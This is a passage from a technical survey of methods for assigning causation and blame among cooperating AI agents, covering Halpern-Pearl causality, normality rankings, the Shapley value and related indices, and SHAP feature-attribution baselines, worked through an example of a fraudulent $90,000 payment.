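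That last result looks too lenient, and Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem. Under their definition, a doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects gets no blame when a patient dies from them. A lawyer would say the doctor should have known, and would calculate the blame from the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. Chockler and Halpern leave open which beliefs to use. This is also a choice of baseline, but for the agent's information rather than its conduct. For AI agents, substituting beliefs in this way may be the only practical option, because it is doubtful that an agent built on a language model has stable beliefs to average over. An investigator can at least ask what probabilities the agent's inputs supported.

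### Where the baseline enters

The definition of an actual cause does not specify a baseline, since condition 2 requires only that some alternative value x′ would have avoided the outcome. But the modeler chooses the variables and the values each can take. Small changes to the payment model change the degrees of responsibility substantially.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
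| C can only approve the payment or be absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B can each also raise an alert that freezes the payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The software reads B's answer only if A has not confirmed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If C's only alternative is to be absent, the model has a removal baseline, and C is not a cause. If C's possible values include rejection, C's degree is 1, even if they also include absence, because a single value that avoids the loss is enough. The definition therefore compares what each agent did with the most helpful thing it could have done within the model. Either A or B could likewise have stopped the payment with an alert, so each has degree 1, whether or not anyone had told it to use alerts.

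The range of values allowed for one agent can also affect another agent's degree of responsibility. In the earlier example of the account that needs two points for acceptance, A's confirmation is worth two points and B's is worth one. Wright counts B as a cause and Puppe does not. Under the 2015 definition, B is not part of a cause. Under the 2005 definition, B is a cause with degree 1/2 if A could have given a one-point confirmation, because B's point would have been decisive if A had given only one. If A could give only two points or none, B's degree is 0. Halpern gives a similar example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. On the older definitions, the smaller polluter is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern doubts whether a legal answer should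 depend on that.

The last row of the table comes from adding a variable. If the software never reads B's answer after A has confirmed, the case is one of preemption, like the two deletions. The model then needs a variable for whether the software used B's confirmation, which it did not. Holding that variable at 0 makes A decisive, but this requires imagining that A refuses, B confirms, and the software still ignores B. Chockler and Halpern note the same oddity in the rock-throwing example, where the contingency requires a perfectly accurate thrower to miss. If the modeller rules out such situations as unreasonable, A's degree returns to 1/2, while B's stays at 0.

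Halpern and Pearl accept this dependence on the modeller. In *Causes and Explanations*, the paper that set out their definition, they describe the choice of variables, and of which contingencies to take seriously, as subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and an engineer can test many of them by rerunning the software. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the modeller must still justify these choices. For example, a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident has to defend the model behind the claim against the other side's objections. So an investigator who reports that A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 should also report which actions the model allowed A to take.

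### What counts as normal

Equations alone cannot reproduce all of people's causal judgments, even with well-chosen variables. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a drink that an assassin has decided not to poison. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which is the same "either is enough" equation as for the two lookups. Yet most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival.

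To fix this, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean statistically common, or in line with a law, a moral rule, a policy or the proper functioning of a machine. The notation s ≽ s′ means that situation s is at least as normal as s′. Some pairs may be impossible to rank. Halpern and Hitchcock then add to condition 2 the requirement that the imagined situation in which the outcome does not happen must be at least as normal as what actually happened. In the bodyguard's case, that situation has poison and no antidote. It is less normal than the actual one in one respect and more normal in another, so the two cannot be ranked, and the antidote is not a cause. When several causes remain, the best is the one whose imagined situation is most normal.

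Whether a failure to act counts as a cause depends on the ranking. Suppose a neighbor does not water an absent homeowner's flowers in hot weather, and they die. If inaction always counts as more normal than action, the neighbor's omission is never a cause. If watering and not watering count as equally normal, the omission is a cause, but so are the omissions of all the other neighbors. If the ranking depends on whether the neighbor had promised to water the flowers, it applies a duty-compliant baseline. In the payment case, a ranking based on C's duties makes rejecting a wrong account more normal than approving it, so C's approval is a cause. A ranking based on how often C approves or rejects payments could reverse this. If C approves 98 payments in 100, rejection is the unusual event, and C's approval is no longer a cause. If C usually rejects wrong accounts, counting only those payments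 would make its approval a cause again, so an investigator who chooses which payments to count is also choosing a baseline.

Experiments suggest that people do use such rankings. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a study by Knobe and Fraser (2008) in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 on average and the same claim about the assistant at −1.2, although both actions were necessary for the problem to occur. Other researchers repeated the study on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the assistant's rating rose to 3.53, even though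 the assistant's action was the same.

The main objection to including norms in a definition of causation is that causation should be a fact about the world. Norms differ between people and institutions, involve values and come in degrees, so including them makes causation subjective and vague. Some philosophers would separate norms from causation. David Lewis treated picking out one cause from many as "invidious discrimination", of no interest to a theory of causation.

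Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objective part is the causal structure, which the equations describe and the ranking does not change. Judging afterwards what caused a particular outcome is a more specialised activity, usually done to assign responsibility or decide what to correct, so it is appropriate to use norms there. People can also argue rationally about a ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock do accept that an investigator must be able to apply the norm before knowing the cause, so a rule such as "don't cause problems" cannot help to identify who caused the problem. Many general instructions to AI agents, such as "do no harm", have this defect.

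The reply is convincing as an account of how people talk about causes. It is less helpful to an investigator who wants separate findings on causation and fault. If C's breach of duty raises C's rank as a cause, and the investigator then weighs the breach again as fault, the breach counts twice. Du and Chen's Audita system, which uses Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, records breaches of duty separately. A ranking can also favor answers of little practical use. If the model includes the fraudster, his malice is the least normal thing in it, so the fraud ranks as the best cause. That ranking is reasonable, but it does not help an engineer decide which agent to repair.

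### Agents that react to one another

In the payment model, no agent responds to what another agent does, but real agents usually respond to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) showed that such responses cause problems for the existing definitions. The processes in the title are a standard model of a team that acts step by step, with each agent seeing only part of the situation. An agent's information state is what it bases its next action on.

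They proposed two properties that a definition of cause should have. One is counterfactual eligibility, under which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the imagined run. In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and always uses a chance unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance and so leaves the water alone at the second. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance, so saving the victim means changing both choices. The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore treats leaving the water alone as part of the cause of death. Counterfactual eligibility rules this out, because the assassin would have found the water unpoisoned in the imagined run. An AI agent that resubmits a payment order whenever the last one has failed raises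 the same problem.

The other property, actual cause-witness minimality, extends condition 3 to the variables in W. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who has seen this poisons the wine instead. The 2015 definition holds the assassin's choice fixed, so it counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because an antidote in the wine would have worked, even though the assassin would then have poisoned the water. Minimality excludes the bodyguard's choice because the assassin's action is already a cause without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a ranking by normality does not solve this case, and they offer a new definition with both properties.

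They tested the definitions on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards from their hands for prize cards. In their version, two agents with fixed rules played as a team against two opponents who chose partly at random. For each of five deck sizes, the researchers took 50 games that the agents' team failed to win and looked for the causes. With six-card hands, the two agents make 12 plays in total. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, the 2015 definition wrongly included two or more of these plays in a cause in at least half of the six-card games, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. In most of the six-card games, the 2015 definition also produced 13 or more causes, of which four or more were not minimal.

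Correcting the violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in a single game was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated the degrees. Enforcing minimality changed Chockler and Halpern's degree, which the researchers adapted to each definition of cause, in only 1 of the 250 games. However, this degree seemed the most sensitive of the five methods to violations of counterfactual eligibility.

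The study also found that the degree creates a perverse incentive, because a worse agent can get a lower degree. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has degree 1. An assassin who would have tried again has degree 1/2, because preventing the outcome also requires changing the second attempt. Triantafyllou and colleagues removed this effect by leaving an agent's own backup actions out of the count. They also replaced the single most incriminating cause with a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome. A cause counts as 0 for any agent that has no part in it, so an agent's degree also reflects how many of the causes it takes part in.

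These results come from agents whose rules the researchers knew completely, in games small enough to search exhaustively. When chance affects the outcome, two models can assign the same probability to every event but imply different outcomes for a particular run if an agent had acted differently. The researchers therefore chose a class of models in which an outcome changes only if the new action made some other outcome relatively more likely. An investigator studying agents built on language models would have to make a similar assumption without knowing the agents' rules.

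More recent work has also tried to divide a fixed total. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider Chockler and Halpern's framework suited mainly to questions about beliefs and intentions. They use the Shapley value to turn a version of the NESS test into shares of responsibility. In their example, two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction after neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If both had braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.12, so Mu and Najib distribute only the remaining 0.88, with 0.64 going to the first car and 0.24 to the second. The first car's share is larger because it was better able to stop. Their baseline is the conduct that would have made a crash least likely, which can be stricter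 than what the rules of the road require.

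## Dividing blame with the Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to the loss, so they don't determine how much each supplier should pay. The Shapley value divides the whole loss among the suppliers. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide what people gain by working together, and others later used it to share the cost of common resources. Dividing blame uses the same calculation, with a harm in place of the gain.

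### The formula

The calculation requires a figure for every possible group of agents. For a group S, one leaves the agents in S at their actual conduct, switches all the others to the baseline, and works out the loss that would have followed. That loss is the coalition value, v(S). With n agents in total, agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and n! is the number of possible orders of n agents. The difference at the end is the rise in the loss when i joins S. The fraction before it is the proportion of orders in which the agents in S, and no others, come before i. The sum is therefore the average rise over all orders.

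Suppose the baseline in the payment case is flawless conduct, in which A and B refuse to confirm the account and C rejects the payment. Then v(S) is $90,000 if S contains C and at least one of A and B, and zero otherwise. The three agents can switch to their actual conduct in six possible orders.

| Order of switching | Rise at A's switch | Rise at B's switch | Rise at C's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
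| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | $90,000 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | $90,000 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | $90,000 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | $90,000 |
| C, A, B | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | $90,000 | 0 |
| Average | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

In four of the orders, C switches after at least one lookup agent, and its switch brings about the whole loss. A's switch does so only when C has already switched and B has not. C therefore bears two-thirds of the blame, and A and B bear a sixth each. Scaling Chockler and Halpern's degrees to add up to the loss gave C only $45,000.

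### What the axioms settle

Many other rules would divide $90,000 among three agents. The usual argument for this one is that it follows from a few requirements, or axioms. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, list the four classical ones:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Nullity: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
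- Additivity: an agent's share of two losses taken together equals the sum of its shares of each.

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four. In the payment case, symmetry makes A's and B's shares equal, and nullity means the agent that emailed the lunch menu gets no blame. Doron-Arad and Mossel find additivity harder to defend than efficiency or nullity, because the two things valued may depend on each other. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that additivity isn't needed, because the Shapley value is also the only formula that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and one other requirement. If an agent contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large as in the second.

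These axioms apply to the coalition values, which can't be calculated until someone chooses what each agent does at its baseline. The axioms don't determine that choice. If C's baseline is absence, C gets no blame and A and B get $45,000 each, and those shares also satisfy all the axioms.

Doron-Arad and Mossel prove a related theorem about credit. They consider a creator, such as a programmer, who could have produced the same result in several ways. Under efficiency and additivity, her credit can depend only on the coalition values for the way she actually chose. They add that counterfactuals may still be used to define those values. For blame, this means that any comparison with other conduct must be made through the baseline, which the axioms do not determine.

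### Counting groups and single corrections

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order, while the Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, gives equal weight to every group. With n agents, 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups leave out any given agent. The four that leave out C are the empty group, A alone, B alone, and A with B. C's switch causes the loss in all but the empty group, so C's index is 3/4. A's switch causes the loss only when C is the sole agent in the group, so A's index is 1/4, as is B's by the same reasoning. The three indices add up to 1.25, which would mean $112,500 in blame for a $90,000 loss.

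Marginal contribution is a simpler measure. It is the saving from correcting one agent while the others stay as they were, which makes it a but-for test measured in dollars. C's marginal contribution is $90,000, and A and B have none. These figures happen to add up to the loss, but marginal contributions need not. If the system had needed both confirmations, correcting any one of the three agents would have prevented the loss, and the total would be $270,000. If the system had no checker and needed only one confirmation, the total would be zero.

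*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same swing for language-model agents. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If an investigator tests each step by redoing it while the other stays wrong, each looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. If the investigator also redoes the other step in every test, each looks irrelevant, and the effects add up to about 0. The Shapley value gives each step 0.5.

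In that method, switching a step to its baseline means letting the agent choose again at that point. This makes the agent's usual behavior the baseline, so an agent that makes the same mistake on nearly every attempt would get almost no blame for it.

Other researchers apply the Shapley value to whole agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to split a system's overall score into a training reward for each agent, with negative values for agents that made the result worse. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines the Shapley value with causal inference to look for the root cause of a failure.

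*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that such scores come from altered reruns, not from the workflow that actually took place. The objection applies to every method with a counterfactual baseline, including the but-for test. It is stronger for language models, because a rerun can end differently by chance even with no changes.

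The number of groups is a practical obstacle. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 agents form more than a million. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore estimates the values from randomly chosen orders, each paired with its reverse. It avoids stopping partway through an order, a common shortcut, because that can miss a decisive step near the end.

### Groups that could have coordinated

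*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blame for harms that nobody could have prevented alone. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. No fisherman could have saved the fish by holding back alone, so a measure of individual blame gives each of them almost zero, although the group is clearly to blame.

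Friedenberg and Halpern first define the blame of a group. They compare what happened with what the group could have arranged by coordinating, for example by fining anyone who overfished:

group blame = δ × (K − extra cost) / K.

Here δ is how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative, and K sets how much the cost of arranging the alternative counts. The group's blame is the highest value that any feasible alternative gives. If the fishermen had no common language and could hardly have coordinated, the cost would be very high and the group's blame close to zero.

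The Shapley formula then divides the whole group's blame among its members, using each smaller group's blame as that coalition's value. If all hundred fishermen have the same beliefs and costs, each gets 1% of the total. No individual's blame is much larger than before, but the individual amounts now add up to the group's blame.

Under this method, A's and B's shares depend on how easily they could have acted together. Suppose that C could have rejected the payment at no cost, and let x be the blame of A and B as a pair. With hindsight about the fraud, x is 1 if they could have arranged a joint refusal at no cost, and 0 if they could not have arranged one at all. The formula assigns x/6 of the blame to each of A and B, and 1 − x/3 to C. At x = 1, the shares are the same as before. At x = 1/2, C's share rises to $75,000, and A's and B's shares fall to $7,500 each. At x = 0, C bears the whole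 loss.

A second example shows how strongly blame depends on beliefs. A bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that each member who applied social pressure would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points, at a cost of 100. Given those beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390. Her own share is 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500.

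Now suppose she believed that the pressure was weaker and added only three points per member. The group's blame falls to 0.317, because the group could have done less to change the outcome. Her share rises from 0.073 to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when she has less effective ways to win over the others. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whether to use the agent's own beliefs and costs or those that society considers reasonable.

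The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that some collective responsibility cannot be divided. He compared it to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients rather than in fixed amounts from each one. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that he would presumably reject the efficiency axiom. His position is reasonable for moral blame but less helpful for a $90,000 loss, which somebody has to bear.

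### Harms that depend on chance

In Mu and Najib's version, the coalition value is the probability of the harm if the agents in the group keep to their actual strategies and the others do whatever makes the harm least likely. For their two cars on the snowy junction, the value is 0.12 if both cars brake. It is 0.6 if only the first car keeps to its actual strategy, because the second then brakes and fails to stop six times in ten. It is 0.2 if only the second car keeps to its strategy, and 1 if both do. The first car's share is 0.64, the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2. The second car's share is 0.24, the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, each would have had zero responsibility, and the crash would count as bad luck.

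Mu and Najib prove that this measure satisfies efficiency, symmetry and nullity, but they note that it is not additive across outcomes in general. This is because the least harmful conduct can differ from one outcome to another. Suppose an agent can pay an invoice at once and lose $90,000 to fraud, or hold it and incur a $20,000 late fee. If it pays, its blame is $90,000 for the fraud and nothing for the late fee, but only $70,000 for the total cost, because holding the invoice would still have cost $20,000. So an investigator who uses the best available conduct as the baseline has to decide which harms to count together.

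*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the Shapley value to traffic accidents one moment at a time. In each imagined run, some vehicles act as safely as possible at the chosen moment while the others repeat what they did. From the next moment on, every vehicle acts as safely as possible. This isolates the effect of conduct at that moment, but it assumes that later agents will correct earlier mistakes. In the payment case, A and B would get no blame, because C would always reject the payment after them.

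### Blame measured against the best policy

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared the Shapley value with four other methods. They judge policies and not single events. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and J is the total reward that a team can expect from its policies, with later rewards counting for less. The amount to divide is the team's inefficiency:

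Δ = J(best policies for the whole team) − J(actual policies).

For a group S, Δ_S is the improvement S could have made by switching to its best policies while everyone else kept their actual policies. This calculation starts from what the agents did and corrects agents, which is the reverse of the payment calculation. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are each the same in either direction.

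The best policy can differ from the one an agent's duties require. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two drivers who collide at a junction, both below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the crash. The other broke no rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. The law-abiding driver gets more of the blame when both are measured against the best policy. The researchers accept this result because they chose to judge only outcomes, and they see their approach as a complement to one based on rules.

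### When better conduct brings more blame

A method of dividing blame should give agents, or their developers, a reason to improve. If one agent alone changes its policy and the team does at least as well as before, that agent's blame should not go up. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this property performance monotonicity, and they prove that no method can have it together with efficiency, symmetry and nullity (which they call invariance).

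In the proof, two agents each make a single choice of 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Any other pair of choices earns 0.9.

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team falls 2 short of the best result, and either agent could have closed the gap alone by choosing 2. Symmetry and efficiency therefore give each agent a blame of 1. Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 while agent 2 still chooses 0. The team earns 0.9, so the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer reduce it, because every pair that includes a 1 earns 0.9. Nullity therefore gives agent 2 no blame, and efficiency gives agent 1 the whole 1.1. Agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

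The rise happens because agent 1's half-measure removed agent 2's chance to put things right. Similarly, an engineer who partly fixes one agent in a company's software could make a second agent's mistakes irrelevant, and the first agent might then take all the blame for whatever still went wrong.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the effect in a simulation. Two agents moved a single figure across a grid of 64 squares towards a goal. One agent steered, sometimes treating higher-penalty squares as ordinary ones. The other supervised and could override a move for a penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the worst squares. The supervisor planned its interventions using an estimate of how often the steering agent would act well, and the researchers varied the accuracy of that estimate.

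The supervisor performed best when its estimate was correct, so its blame should have been lowest then. This was true with marginal contribution, but with the Shapley value its blame was lowest at an incorrect estimate. The Banzhaf index had the same fault because it equals the Shapley value when there are only two agents. With either of these two methods, a developer who wanted to minimise the supervisor's blame would have had a reason to leave the estimate wrong.

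Doron-Arad and Mossel find a comparable conflict over credit. In their proof, a creator can produce either a valuable version of a result that rests entirely on someone else's earlier work or a nearly worthless version that is all her own. Any rule with efficiency, additivity and nullity gives her credit only for the second, so she has a reason to produce it. They show that dropping additivity removes the conflict. For example, a rule can split the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed to any version. But this rule rewards people whose work nobody used, and a similar rule for blame would penalise agents for what they might have done.

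### Too much blame, or none

In another simulation, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower path. At each step, the team gained a point if the total weight of the agents on the lower path reached a threshold, and lost a point if not. The agents' policy was always to take the upper path, so the team lost a point at every step. The threshold was 1, 7, 9 or 10, which required at least one, two, three or four agents, respectively, to switch paths. The fifth method in the comparison, max-efficient rationality, assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have saved by itself.

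The weights and thresholds determine how much blame each method assigns in total, as a percentage of the team's inefficiency.

| Fewest agents that had to change | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 125% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Three | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
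| Four | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

When any agent could have fixed the problem alone, marginal contribution assigns each agent the full inefficiency, so the total blame is four times the inefficiency. When at least two agents have to change together, it assigns no blame, which is a serious weakness in a method meant for cooperating agents. The Banzhaf index assigns too little blame in three of the four cases and too much in the fourth.

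The researchers propose a method called average participation. It finds the improvement each group of agents could have made and divides it equally among the members whose correction would change the result for at least one group. An agent's blame is the sum of its shares divided by the number of non-empty groups.

In the payment case, there are seven such groups. Neither A nor B could have saved anything alone, but each of the other five groups could have saved the whole $90,000. C gets the full amount for the group containing only C, half for each of its two pairs, and a third for the group of three. These shares add up to 7/3, and dividing by seven gives 1/3 of the $90,000, or $30,000. The five methods compare as follows.

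| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Banzhaf index | $22,500 | $22,500 | $67,500 | $112,500 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Average participation | $17,143 | $17,143 | $30,000 | $64,286 |

All five methods use flawless conduct as the baseline, yet C's share ranges from $30,000 to $90,000. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the choice of baseline.

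Average participation never assigns more than the total, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, in which an agent that improves gets no extra blame as long as its change does not alter which agents matter. In the two-agent proof, agent 1's change does alter which agents matter, but its blame still falls from 1 to 0.73. However, a third of the remaining shortfall goes unassigned. In the payment case, the unassigned amount is about $25,700. An engineer who only wants to rank the agents may accept that gap, but a company that wants to recover its money would not.

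### When the investigator lacks the full record

All these calculations assume that the investigator knows the agents' policies, but in practice they have to be estimated from data. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A method is Blackstone-consistent if no agent gets more blame under uncertainty than it would get if the investigator knew the policies. An investigator using the Shapley value can meet this condition by calculating each agent's share under every plausible set of policies and assigning it the lowest.

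Suppose B's record in the payment case is missing, but the investigator knows that A confirmed the account and C approved the payment. If B also confirmed, the shares are $15,000 for A, $15,000 for B and $60,000 for C. If B refused, the loss required both A's confirmation and C's approval, so A and C get $45,000 each. Across the two possibilities, the lowest shares are $15,000 for A, nothing for B and $45,000 for C, which leaves $30,000 unassigned.

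The researchers compared this approach with two less cautious ones in simulations. Using a single best estimate of the policies typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Assuming the best-performing policies that fitted the data kept the total blame within bounds, but one agent could still get more than its true share. The Blackstone-consistent version never blamed any agent too much, though the total it assigned shrank as the uncertainty grew. It was also slower, taking about 92 seconds with four agents, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary Shapley value.

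When the researchers adapted all five methods in this way, average participation stayed closest to its own full-information result, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when uncertainty was fairly low. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such caution has a drawback, because agents that escape blame for bad conduct have less reason to change it.

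## Lessons from feature attribution in explainable AI

Researchers used the Shapley value to explain the output of single models before teams of language-model agents existed. For example, a fraud model might give an invoice a score of 0.9 based on the amount, the age of the bank account and the sender's country. Feature attribution divides that score among the inputs, or features. Each input takes the place of an agent, and the coalition value v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The best-known tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

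A model built for three inputs can't run on two, so calculating v(S) requires substituting a value for each missing input. That value is the counterfactual baseline. Switching an agent to its baseline makes the same kind of substitution, so objections to how researchers fill in missing inputs may also apply to how they divide blame.

### Three ways to fill in a missing input

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a model with two inputs, only one of which affects the output. In a version of this example about invoice fraud, X₁ is 1 if the supplier's bank account is new, and X₂ is 1 if the sender's email address is new. The fraud score is X₁. In the company's records, half of the invoices have both a new account and a new address, and the other half have neither, so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

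Suppose an invoice has both a new account and a new address, so its score is 1. An attribution method could set a missing input to zero, average it over all past invoices, or average it only over those that match the inputs already in place.

| Value of a missing input | v(neither) | v(account) | v(email) | v(both) | Account's share | Email's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
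| Average over all invoices | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average over matching invoices | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, knowing that the email address is new raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1, because every past invoice with a new address also had a new account. If the account is already known, the address adds nothing. The address's attribution is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4. Each row satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own coalition values, yet the email address, which the model does not use, gets half of the total in the last row and nothing in the other two.

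Zero is the easiest baseline to use, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that its meaning can be arbitrary. If an engineer had coded old accounts as 1 and new ones as 0, the invoice's first input would already equal the baseline, so the account would get no share of the same score. Zero can also be physically impossible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which covers models of physical systems, recommends choosing the baseline case by case and using an average for quantities such as density. In its own test, though, switching between zero and an average had little effect on how faithfully the attributions reflected the model.

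### Many Shapley values

The usual argument for SHAP was that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reply in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this uniqueness means little when researchers can define the coalition values in so many ways. They propose testing the axioms on the model itself. An input that the model does not use should get no attribution, and the conditional version (the last row of the table) fails this test.

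They also show the failure on real data, using a linear model trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional version still gave shares to the other seven. The conditional version is also very sensitive to rare values. If a patient shares no exact measurement with anyone else in the data, any single measurement identifies the patient and so predicts the output. Every input then gets the same share, whatever the model does with it. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data produced this result.

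Sundararajan and Najmi's preferred version, Baseline Shapley, fills in missing inputs from one chosen reference case. They prove that only this version satisfies a longer list of axioms, but the proof assumes the reference case has already been chosen. They see the freedom to choose it as useful. For example, a rejected loan applicant can finish school but can't get younger, so a helpful reference case keeps the applicant's age and changes the level of education. They admit that sometimes no single choice is compelling, and suggest averaging the results over many reference cases.

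This objection applies fully to agents. In the payment case, C's share is $60,000 if its baseline is flawless conduct and nothing if its baseline is absence. Weakening the axioms doesn't help either. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that their result about credit still holds when a looser condition replaces additivity.

Averaging over baselines is less useful for assigning blame to agents than for explaining model predictions. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that averaging makes explanations of predictions more stable, but the average of C's two shares is $30,000, which is not the correct share under either baseline.

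Stable results can also be misleading. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same credit model and the same rejected applicant, each time using a different random sample of past cases to fill in the missing inputs. The two runs had none of their three most important inputs in common. Condensing the past cases into a few typical ones made the results more consistent, but they could then differ sharply from results based on all the data. Hwang and colleagues explain that changing the set of past cases changes the quantity being estimated. Likewise, if ten investigators all remove C from the system and find that C made no difference, their agreement is not evidence that removal was the right comparison.

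### Causes and clues

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version, the middle row of the table, against the conditional one. They treat the inputs as causes of the model's output, whatever the relationships between the corresponding things in the world. Setting one input by hand leaves the others as they were, so the missing inputs should keep their ordinary distribution. In Pearl's notation, where do(X = x) means setting X to x by intervention,

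v(S) = E[output | do(inputs in S = their actual values)].

The conditional version conditions on observing a feature's value instead of setting it with "do". A new email address then gets a share of the attribution because it suggests that the account is new. Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version in theory, but their software approximated it with the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the theory should have used the interventional version too.

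They support this with experiments on linear models, in which the interventional version came closer to the correct shares. But they defined the correct share as an input's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what the interventional version gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the software computes the interventional answer well, while the case for wanting that answer depends on the causal argument.

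The conditional version can help detect discrimination. A lending model might rely on a postcode that closely tracks race without using race itself. The interventional version would give race a share of zero, while the conditional version can reveal the connection. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two a "catch-22", because the conditional version requires modelling how all the inputs are related and the interventional version tests the model on unrealistic inputs.

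The causal argument is much stronger for blame. Suppose a reporting agent writes "account verified" in a daily summary whenever A confirms an account, and nothing reads the summary. The entry is good evidence of what A did, so the conditional version could give the reporting agent part of the blame for the loss. An engineer might monitor that agent's output to spot trouble early, but correcting the output would not have reduced the loss.

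*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers an alternative in which setting one input also changes whatever that input causes. This is closer to how agents work, since later agents read what earlier ones wrote. Applying this method to agents requires knowing how the later agents would have reacted, whereas an investigator of feature attributions can often do without the equivalent knowledge.

### Inputs that never occur

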